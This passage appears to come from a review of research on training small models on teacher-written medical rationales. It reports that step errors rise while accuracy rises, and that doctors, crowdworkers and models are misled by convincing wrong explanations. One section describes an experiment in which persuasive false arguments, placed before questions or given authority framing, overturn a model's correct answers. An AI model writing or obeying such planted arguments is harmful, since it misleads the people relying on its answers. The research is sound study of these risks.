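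### Judging one step at a time

For each of the 1,273 test questions, the researchers took one rationale the student wrote before training and one it wrote after. A program split each rationale into at most 12 steps, at the numbered points if the student had used them and at paragraph breaks if not.

Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged each step by itself. It saw the question, the options, the correct answer and the step, and marked the step as correct, an error or uncertain. The prompt told it to ignore tone, so that a false claim would count as an error whether the student wrote "X is" or "X may be". The step-error rate leaves out the uncertain steps:

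$$\text{step-error rate} = \frac{n_{\text{error}}}{n_{\text{error}} + n_{\text{correct}}}$$

A rationale with four correct steps, two errors and two uncertain steps has a rate of 2/6, or 33%. The table gives the totals for MedQA.

| Writer of the rationales | Correct | Error | Uncertain | Step-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7,081 | 3,117 | 997 | 30.6% |
| Student after training | 4,058 | 4,113 | 791 | 50.3% |
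| Student trained on a weaker teacher's rationales | 4,749 | 3,312 | 809 | 41.1% |
| The main teacher | 5,700 | 1,194 | 301 | 17.3% |

After training, the student's rationales had fewer steps on average, and more of them were wrong. The average number of correct steps fell from about 5.6 to 3.2, while the number of wrong steps rose from about 2.4 to 3.2.

These totals give long rationales more weight than short ones. When Jiang and colleagues instead averaged the changes for each question, the rise was 16.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7).

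The student can't simply have copied its teacher's mistakes, because it made errors almost three times as often as the teacher. The student of the weaker teacher also made fewer errors than the student of the stronger one, at least according to Kimi. The researchers think that the student learned the form of an expert's explanation without the knowledge needed to get the content right. For example, a student might learn from the anaemia question that a good rationale uses a blood test to rule out thalassaemia trait. It might then write a similar sentence about another disease but get the test result wrong, because it doesn't know what the test would show.

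### Could the judge be at fault?

A language model that grades medical reasoning can make mistakes, and some could produce a gap like this one. Kimi had the correct answer, so it might have penalized the student for considering anything else. It might also have marked down the trained student's rationales for their style, despite instructions to ignore it. The program also split the two sets of rationales differently, because 22% of the untrained student's rationales had numbered steps and only 9% of the trained student's did. A paragraph usually contains more claims than a numbered step, so it has more chances to contain an error.

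Jiang and colleagues tested each of these possibilities on the first 500 questions and also tried two other judges. The table gives the step-error rates in percent.

| Version of the audit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main audit (all 1,273 questions) | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Kimi without the correct answer | 28.8 | 46.2 |
| Kimi, with the two writing styles swapped | 26.1 | 47.7 |
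| Kimi, with all text cut into chunks of equal length | 59.1 | 77.3 |
| GLM-4-32B as judge | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| Hunyuan-A13B as judge | 18.2 | 26.0 |

The rate went up in every version. To swap the styles, the researchers had Kimi rewrite the untrained student's steps as flowing prose and the trained student's as a numbered outline. Kimi also confirmed that the meaning had survived and judged the result, so this check is less independent than it looks.

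The results from the other two judges, GLM and Hunyuan, are weaker evidence. Both models are smaller than Kimi, and they marked more than half of all steps as uncertain. If all those steps were correct, the rise would shrink to 1.6 points with GLM and 0.25 with Hunyuan. Kimi marked only about 9% of steps as uncertain, and its rise stays at about 18 points whether those steps count as correct or as errors. With GLM, the rise was also almost twice as large when the prompt didn't tell it to ignore tone, so without that instruction, a judge's marks partly reflect how confident a sentence sounds.

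The direction of the change is much better established than its size, and the 50.3% is not a reliable estimate of the true share of false steps. The judges' rates for the untrained student range from 9.7% to 30.6% on similar text, and cutting the text differently doubles Kimi's figure, because one false claim makes a whole long chunk count as false.

Clinicians found a gap as well, though Jiang and colleagues describe the exercise differently in their abstract and appendix. In the abstract, two clinical experts each labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found a rise of about 13 points. In the appendix, a blinded audit of 150 steps found a rise of 13.3 points and a difference of 38.3 points between the trained student and its teacher. The researchers drew the 150 steps from separate groups and weighted the results by Kimi's totals, so the 13.3 depends partly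 on Kimi's counts. Still, a medically trained reader ranked the three models in the same order as Kimi did and flagged the same kinds of medical error.

### Worse even when the answer is right

The explanations got worse after training, even when the answers were correct. On the 784 questions where the rationales from before and after training both ended in the correct option, the step-error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. On the 207 questions where both ended in a wrong option, it rose from 49.4% to 74.8%. A correct answer was therefore a sign of better reasoning both before and after training.

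An answer filter would keep all of the trained student's rationales for the 784 questions. A developer who then trained another model on them would be using rationales in which more than a third of the judged steps contain an error.

The student's step-error rate also rose on two more medical exams. On 500 questions from MedMCQA, it rose from 32.2% to 49.5%, while accuracy barely changed (59.6% before training and 59.4% after), so explanations can get worse even when the answers don't improve. On 298 questions from Medbullets, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.4%, and the share of text chunks with an error rose from 65.5% to 78.4%. Even the teacher had an error rate of 44.3% on these questions, which again shows how much the rate depends on the way the program divides the text.

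Jiang and colleagues also trained four other students on the same kind of rationales. The table gives the results on the first 500 MedQA questions, with one answer per question and no voting.

| Student | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Step errors before (%) | Step errors after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 | 76.6 | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
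| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

Training seems to harm the reasoning of larger models less. The reasoning of the two larger Qwen models got worse by about 6 and 8 points, compared with 19 for the smallest. That would fit the idea that the student imitates explanations it lacks the knowledge to write, because a larger model usually knows more medicine. But even the 32-billion-parameter student wrote less accurate reasoning after training, and the researchers tested nothing larger.

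### Where the pattern fails

Mistral-7B is the exception in the table. Its accuracy rose by 19 points, and its step-error rate fell. The researchers attribute this to Mistral starting out so weak that the teacher's rationales could improve its reasoning as well as its answers. Before training, more than half of its judged steps were wrong.

This improvement may not be real, however. Kimi marked 0.1% of Mistral's steps as uncertain before training and 14.9% after. The step-error rate excludes these steps. If they were all wrong, the share of wrong steps would be about 57% both before and after training, and if they were all correct, the share would have fallen by about 15 points. Mistral's rationales were also irregularly formatted, which makes their steps harder to compare.

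On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, training did not clearly change the step-error rate. A separate Qwen3-8B student trained on rationales for science questions improved from 92.6% to 94.6% accuracy. Its step-error rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6% when the researchers pooled all the steps, but rose by 1.1 points when they averaged over questions. The direction differs because the trained student wrote shorter rationales, and a single error makes up a larger share of a short rationale.

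The researchers expect little harm on school science questions. The explanations are short and closely tied to the options they support, so most mistakes in them would lead to a different option. Checking only the final diagnosis in a medical case leaves much more of the explanation unchecked, because it may cover symptoms, tests, causes and competing diseases.

The result in mathematics is harder to interpret. After a student was trained on rationales for the grade-school problems in GSM8K, its accuracy barely changed (92.4% before, 92.6% after), but its step-error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. Jiang and colleagues don't count this as a second example of the medical result, because the teacher's own step-error rate was 8.8%, higher than the student's before training. That is reasonable, since a student may get worse simply by imitating a less accurate teacher. The result is still a concern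 for anyone who wants to train on such rationales, because the steps got worse and the accuracy score didn't show it.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), published a year earlier, found a different trade-off in medicine. It separates the factual correctness of a reasoning step, scored with a "Knowledge Index", from its information gain, or how far the step reduces uncertainty about the answer. A true but unhelpful statement such as "Ferritin is a protein" would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

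In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, the student models' reasoning steps became more factual after fine-tuning on medical rationales, with the Knowledge Index rising from 49.71 to 63.40. But the steps' information gain, which measures how much they help to decide the question, fell by 38.9% according to the abstract and by 37.1% according to the main text.

Factual accuracy rose here, whereas it fell for Qwen3-8B. The starting point may explain the difference. An index of about 50 suggests a model that got many of its facts wrong, as Mistral did, and such a model has a lot to learn from a teacher. But the two studies also used different training rationales and different ways of checking facts, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. The rise does show that fine-tuning on medical rationales doesn't always reduce factual accuracy.

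### How the votes moved

If the trained student made more factual errors, it's odd that it chose the right option more often. Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions that the untrained student already answered correctly in many of its samples, but not in enough for the correct answer to win the vote.

Suppose the untrained student answers the anaemia question 64 times, and the trained student does the same. The counts here are invented.

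| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A. Iron deficiency | 26 | 44 |
| B. Thalassaemia trait | 30 | 14 |
| C. Anaemia of chronic disease | 6 | 5 |
| D. Sideroblastic anaemia | 2 | 1 |
| Winner | B (wrong) | A (correct) |

Before training, the student already answered iron deficiency in 26 of its 64 attempts. Training moved another 18 votes to that answer, which changed the overall vote from wrong to right. Eighteen votes is the average shift that Jiang and colleagues found when the correct option had been the runner-up.

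The researchers sorted all 1,273 questions by where the correct option ranked in the untrained student's vote. The last column comes from a smaller set of 500 questions.

| Place of the correct option before training | Questions | Change in its share of the vote (points) | Vote went from wrong to right | Vote went from right to wrong | Change in step-error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
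| First | 951 | −2.2 | 0 | 40 | +6.0 |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 | 123 | 0 | +10.9 |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 | 21 | 0 | +19.5 |
| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 | 8 | 0 | +13.7 |
| No votes | 48 | +18.5 | 7 | 0 | +14.8 |

Before training, the correct option won the student's vote on 951 of the 1,273 questions. After training, it won on 159 more questions and no longer won on 40 of the original 951, for a total of 1,070, or the reported 84.1%. On 123 of the 159 questions gained, the correct option had been the runner-up before training.

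Voting makes the improvement look larger than it is for a single answer. The average share of samples per question with the correct option rose from 71.4% to 76.2%, about half the rise in accuracy with voting. Someone who asks the trained student once and reads its rationale gets this smaller improvement along with the full increase in errors.

The untrained student's votes also partly predicted which missed questions it would get right after training. A simple model given only those votes ranked the missed questions with an AUROC of 0.763. When none of the 64 samples had been correct, training rarely helped: the student then got right 7 of 48 such questions on MedQA, 4 of 287 on MedMCQA and 4 of 78 on Medbullets. Training mostly made the student better at choosing among answers it could already produce, which may require little new medical knowledge.

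The step-error rate rose in every row, including the questions the student had already been answering correctly, so the new errors didn't come only from hard questions it had just learned to answer. Jiang and colleagues don't name the judge for this column. Its figures average only about 8 points when weighted by the number of questions, which is half of Kimi's overall result and close to GLM's, so GLM may have been the judge.

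### Where the errors are, and why hedging misses them

The researchers used keywords to sort the steps by their role in the argument. For example, a step containing "rule out" counted as eliminating an option, and one containing "could be" counted as proposing a diagnosis. The error rate rose for every kind of step, but most for those that proposed or compared diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. The other kinds rose by between 15.6 and 20.4 percentage points.

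A doctor would care most about the diagnostic steps, but the peak in these steps may come partly from the way Kimi judged them. Kimi had the correct answer, which can make a step that considers a different diagnosis look wrong. When Kimi judged without the answer, the rate for these steps rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the rise was no longer statistically significant. The overall increase persisted without the answer, so the evidence for a general decline is stronger than the evidence that diagnostic steps declined most.

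Within a single rationale, words like "may" and "possibly" are a fairly good sign of which steps are wrong. Steps with a hedge were about 24 points more likely to contain an error than steps without one, both before and after training. But the amount of hedging hardly changed with training (0.40 before and 0.42 after, on the researchers' measure), even though far more of the steps were wrong afterward.

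If two in five steps contain a hedge and the overall error rates are those from the main audit, about 21% of the plain statements and 45% of the hedged ones would be wrong before training. After training, the figures would be roughly 41% and 64%. A plain statement from the trained student would then be almost as likely to be wrong as a hedged statement from the untrained one. A reader who had learned to trust the plain statements could not tell from the wording that they had become much less reliable.

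Training hadn't destroyed the student's ability to hedge. Jiang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in the untrained model's late layers that controls hedging words. Removing it where the model was inclined to hedge cut the probability of a hedging word from 0.504 to 0.0017. A separate comparison of the models before and after training pointed to the same late layers in Qwen, Llama and Mistral.

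If training had caused the errors by changing these layers, keeping the layers fixed should have reduced the errors. The researchers trained another student with the layers frozen, so that fine-tuning couldn't change them. Kimi marked errors in 43.8% of this student's steps, compared with 44.3% when no layers were frozen and 44.8% when a different group was frozen.

A simple classifier that read the student's internal activity could predict which steps Kimi would mark as wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.82 both before and after training. This doesn't prove that the activity represents the errors themselves. Later steps contain more errors, and the classifier could easily detect a step's position in the rationale, so part of its success came from position.

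### Does the student answer first and explain afterwards?

An obvious explanation is that the student model picks an option immediately and then writes whatever seems to support it. It would then tend to choose the right answers but explain them badly, like a teacher model that can see the answer key.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues had the student model write a full rationale and noted the option it ended with. Then they cut the rationale off before the first step, after the first step, after the second, and so on. At each point they added the words "The answer is (" and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D. If the student settles on an answer before reasoning, its final option should be the most probable before the first step and remain so at every later cut.

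Training moved the student the other way:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average step at which the answer settled for good | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability of that answer during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Steps with words of correction or backtracking | 6.8% | 8.2% |

The trained student model was less confident in its answer at the start, settled on it later and wavered more along the way. The researchers conclude that it isn't just justifying an answer it has already chosen.

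Their test is good evidence that training didn't make the student more likely to choose an answer before reasoning, but weaker evidence that the student reaches its answer by reasoning. Even after training, the eventual answer had a probability of 0.64 before the first word of reasoning, and it settled after fewer than two steps on average. The student's MedQA rationales averaged about seven steps, so it probably wrote much of the text after choosing. Some of the errors could still come from explaining an answer it had already chosen.

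Jiang and colleagues say they haven't found the full cause of the errors. Their explanation, that the student imitates an expert's form, fits the results from different students and subjects, but they didn't test it directly. One direct test would be to train a student only on rationales whose facts it already knows and see whether the errors still increase.

### Correct answers with flawed reasons, before any distillation

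Models gave bad reasons for correct answers before anyone trained them on rationales, as the untrained Qwen3-8B did in about a fifth of its steps. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) described an early medical example in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, on 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and then reason to an answer.

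GPT-4V chose the correct option 81.6% of the time. Physicians scored 77.8% without reference materials, a difference that could be due to chance. With reference materials, they scored 95.2%. The physicians then read the model's rationales alongside the journal's explanations. They found a flaw in 35.5% of the rationales that led to correct answers, or about 60 of 169.

The most common flaw in GPT-4V's correct answers was a faulty description of the image, which appeared in 27.2% of them. Flawed reasoning appeared in 12.4% and flawed medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two pictures taken from different angles showed the same kind of skin lesion. In another, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar eye condition.

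Only one physician judged each question in the main analysis. When Jin and colleagues had more physicians judge the 34 questions in general internal medicine, they agreed moderately on the image descriptions and medical knowledge, and more on the reasoning. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917. This is weak evidence, since each specialty had only one physician, but it suggests that stronger judges could have found a rate higher than 35.5%.

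GPT-4V is an old model, and its trouble with images doesn't apply to a text-only exam like MedQA. The medical knowledge in its rationales was fairly reliable. The Qwen3-8B audit had no images, and its judge checked the facts.

### Reactor operators

Nuclear power has a similar exam, but so far no one has done a similar audit. Until 2021, people who wanted to operate a reactor in the United States had to score at least 80% on a multiple-choice exam on engineering fundamentals, set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, trained an open model to take it. They used 14 past exams, with 697 scorable questions in total.

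The teacher model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, produced the rationales by answer-visible generation. It received each question with its options, the correct answer and passages from official handbooks, and had to explain step by step why the answer was correct. The student model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, was trained on 3,577 of these explanations.

| | Questions answered correctly (%) | Papers passed, of 14 |
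|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.94 | 0 |
| Before training, with handbook passages | 62.27 | 0 |
| After training | 75.61 | 4 |
| After training, with handbook passages | 79.77 | 8 |

These gains are large, but it's impossible to tell how much of them came from the explanations, because Hwang and colleagues didn't train a student on the answers alone. Their training questions also came from the same official question bank that supplied most of the exam. They removed every training question whose wording matched a test question. Some near-copies remained, but leaving out the test questions that most resembled the training set barely changed the best score.

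The gains were also uneven. Without handbook passages, the student's score on text-only questions rose from 47.24% to 78.07%, while its score on questions with a diagram fell from 71.32% to 65.44%. The two groups cover different topics, so the diagrams may not be the reason for the difference.

In one variant, the student was also given handbook passages during training, and it scored about two points lower than the ordinary student given the same kind of passages in the exam. Gemini had written its explanations from one set of passages, but the student was trained with passages picked by a different search method. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch lowered the score. An explanation could confidently state a fact that the student's passages didn't support, and training would teach the student to do the same. Hwang and colleagues haven't tested this, and with only one training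 run per version, the two-point difference could be due to chance.

Hwang and colleagues didn't check whether the rationales from Gemini or the student were true. They acknowledge that a correct answer earns the same mark whether its reasoning is sound or faulty, and that the student could pick up a systematic error from its only teacher without anyone noticing.

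## Do doctors, other readers and other models notice a convincing wrong explanation?

Most people in an early experiment did not notice when a convincing explanation was wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a collection that other crowdworkers had written to be hard to verify. The participants were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), both the passages and the explanation, or two explanations that argued for opposite verdicts.

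ChatGPT had access to the passages, and its ordinary explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Readers who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those with passages and 74% for those with an explanation. Readers with an explanation took about one minute per claim, while those with passages took about two and a half.

These averages obscure how accurate readers were when ChatGPT was wrong. The table shows the readers' accuracy, in percent, split by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict.

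| What readers saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |

Readers did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many wrote that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Adding the passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but that difference could be due to chance.

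Readers who did reject a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). ChatGPT, for example, rejected the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave the facts that confirmed it. A reader can catch that mistake without knowing who Hughes was. The rationale that says thalassaemia trait never causes small red cells has no such contradiction, so a reader has to know some haematology to catch it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often than GPT-3.5 did, so readers would have this clue less often.

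### What an argument for each side gained and lost

Showing both sides made readers much less likely to accept a wrong verdict, but it also made them less likely to accept a right one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model is right. Write q for that share, R for the readers' accuracy when the model is right and W for their accuracy when it is wrong:

$$\text{accuracy} = qR + (1-q)W$$

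With q at 0.78, this gives about 69% for two opposing explanations and 76% for a single one, close to the 74% that Si and colleagues measured. If readers behaved the same way, the two formats would do equally well with a model that was right 60% of the time. By the same calculation, a single explanation is better than the Wikipedia passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time.

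Readers who saw explanations for and against a claim most often compared how convincing they were (42% of the reasons they gave). That is risky when the model can write well for either side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The model repeated this ranking in its explanation for the claim and gave the correct one, fifth, in its explanation against it. A reader who doesn't know the ranking can only judge by how well each explanation is written.

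Another 27% of the reasons were that both explanations supported the same verdict. ChatGPT had sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, so readers could infer which side was right. They would not have this clue with a teacher model that can justify every option fluently.

### Agreement can rise without better decisions

Studies of advice measure at least three outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Trust* is how reliable or helpful the reader considers the advice. *Agreement* is how often the reader's answer matches the model's. *Accuracy* is how often the reader's decision is correct, which is usually what matters to a patient.

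Because each claim is either true or false, readers who are right 35% of the time when ChatGPT is wrong must agree with it the other 65%. Over all the claims, readers given a single explanation agreed with ChatGPT about 82% of the time and were right about 74% of the time. A developer who measured only agreement would count it as a success whenever a reader accepted a wrong explanation.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive writing makes this worse. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

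Persuasion had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to lower accuracy. It also didn't change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People agreed with GPT-4o more when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, and probably also when the explanation was mildly persuasive. Extreme persuasion raised agreement less, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

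An unplanned further analysis suggests why more agreement with GPT-4o didn't lead to more correct answers. People who saw explanations followed GPT-4o's predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance.

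The null result on accuracy may not carry over to medicine. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could discover that the advice was unreliable. Doctors seldom get such quick feedback. The explanations also concerned uncertain outcomes. "He studies five hours a week and has never failed a class" can be a good reason to expect a pass even if the student then fails. A false statement about ferritin, however, is a factual error that a reader could in principle catch by looking it up.

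Trusting an explanation doesn't always lead people to agree with the prediction either. Marusich and colleagues describe earlier work by Martens and others, in which people found model-written narratives more convincing than a technical breakdown of a prediction in 93% of cases, but the narratives didn't change how often people's own decisions matched the prediction.

### Radiologists and the format of advice

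Doctors know far more about their field than a crowdworker knows about a random Wikipedia topic, so they should be better at catching mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each, with scans, from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The radiologists typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without a model. The rest saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

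- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each (a "differential diagnosis")
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. In the table, "followed" means that the radiologist gave GPT-4's diagnosis or the first item on its list. The ranges come from splitting the cases by whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

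| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | 75 | 65 (first item) | 80 |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right (%) | 81–90 | 75–88 | 91–94 |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong (%) | 25–31 | 63–80 | 30 |

Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Radiologists who saw a list followed GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often than the other groups followed a wrong diagnosis.

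Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it came with almost none, so there is little sign that the reasoning itself exposed the mistake. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. The step-by-step figure is also based on just four cases.

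Some of the 12-point gain must have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a single diagnosis and 13 when it ranked five. The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, but the advantage disappeared when they included only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, participants' accuracy was 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with a list and 94% with reasoning, against 78% in the control group. The researchers note that this second check excludes cases in which the advice made the biggest difference.

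When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed it 94% of the time if the explanation contained an error and 91% of the time if it didn't. They were right to accept the diagnosis, and some may have noticed the error and ignored it. But someone who looked only at their diagnoses couldn't have told that any of the explanations contained errors.

The radiologists' opinions wouldn't have revealed much either. All three groups rated the advice about equally helpful, although the accuracy of their decisions differed.

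### Would a case for every option protect a doctor?

The ranked list of five is the closest this experiment comes to justifying every option. It made radiologists more likely to accept a wrong verdict, which seems to conflict with the finding that opposing arguments made crowdworkers less likely to accept one.

The ranking may explain the difference. ChatGPT's two explanations came with no indication of which to prefer, but the first item on a ranked list is a recommendation. The correct diagnosis was on GPT-4's list in 16 cases but came first in only 13, so in three cases a radiologist could have found it further down. Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. This effect wouldn't apply to a multiple-choice exam, where the options are already on the page.

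The short justifications may also contribute to the problem. Each one can be true and still omit the finding that counts against its diagnosis, as the argument for thalassaemia trait omits ferritin. A doctor given five such entries would have a reason to accept each diagnosis, but only their order to help choose between them.

A developer who wants to show doctors a case for every option would therefore do better to shuffle the options and include the evidence against each one. Neither experiment tested that combination, and the crowdworker results suggest that it would also cause some errors, because readers who must choose between arguments sometimes abandon a correct answer.

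### Doctors given wrong advice

GPT-4's mistakes in the radiology experiment happened naturally, so the cases it got wrong may also have been the harder ones. Planting the errors removes this problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

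Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points on those. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted GPT-4o, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger. Because the comparison group had good advice, the study doesn't show whether those given the errors would have done better with no advice.

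Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and about a third of the rest were wrong, which is probably a higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

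A warning can recover some of the loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both kinds of warning together, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes and how much from a red light on a particular case.

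### Evidence that seems to support the wrong answer

The most useful of these experiments here separates doctors who should have changed their minds from those who shouldn't have. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. After giving a first answer, each physician saw the answer from a model called CORA, with passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, whatever they thought of that answer, and could then change their own.

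The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's advice helped change 110 answers from wrong to right, while 23 changed from right to wrong. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was initially right and the other was wrong.

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
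| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians were very good at resisting wrong advice that seemed to lack support, but nearly two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Checking the citations was still sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But a doctor who relies on this check will be misled when a wrong answer comes with evidence that seems to fit, which is the kind of text that every-option justification produces on request.

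The 57-point drop in the second row probably overstates the effect of the citations, because the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians judged the support themselves, and a physician who was already unsure of the first answer may have been more willing to count a vague passage as support. The row also covers only 48 decisions.

Showing a model's reasoning may not help where citations fail. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians made a second attempt at a diagnosis after seeing a model's answer and a third after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their performance often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't undo this. The physicians tended to rate those answers as neutral or poor, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong but couldn't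 use that to reach a better diagnosis. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with one confidence interval running from about 6 to 5,868.

Most of this evidence comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that evidence from randomized studies of diagnostic support in general also comes mostly from written cases. A doctor with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague, but has less time to read an explanation carefully.

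### Models as readers

Systems like PINTO give one model's rationales to a second model, which has to judge whether to rely on them. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested how easily a false rationale can change a model's answer. The model reading the rationales was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Ni chose 300 four-option questions that Qwen had answered correctly in all seven preliminary tests, and for each one picked the wrong option Qwen was most inclined to choose. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote the most persuasive false argument it could for that option.

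Without advice, Qwen got about 1% of these questions wrong. It got 67% wrong when the question followed a note that recommended a wrong option and included the false argument for it. When it was wrong, it nearly always chose the option the note recommended. When the same note came after the answer options, Qwen got 40% wrong.

A bare note, such as "The answer is B", caused far fewer errors than the argument, especially when Qwen read them first. The order also had the opposite effect, with the note causing more errors after the options (22%) than before the question (about 14%). A second, independently worded version of the prompt gave the same pattern. Ni doesn't establish why the order matters so much, but it's a practical concern for anyone who puts rationales into a prompt.

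Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organizer rather than another participant also raised the error rate by 10 to 27 points. Replacing a hesitant tone with a confident one did the same, though neither change is evidence that the answer is correct.

Ni then tried reminding Qwen of its earlier work. On questions that Qwen sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, showing it a correct solution it had already written removed about half of the false argument's effect. The protection was similar when the prompt attributed the solution to someone else. But Qwen also stuck to wrong solutions that were already in the prompt. A note giving only the correct answer fixed 80% of Qwen's wrong answers when it saw no earlier solution, but only 23% when it saw its own wrong one.

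The 67% can't be generalized to other models, because Ni tested only one, with its extended reasoning switched off, and asked for only two to four sentences of explanation. Models also vary widely in how easily they are swayed. In an experiment by Kumar and Chopra that Ni cites, a note labelled as coming from a verified source overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

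### When the wrong explanation comes from a doctor

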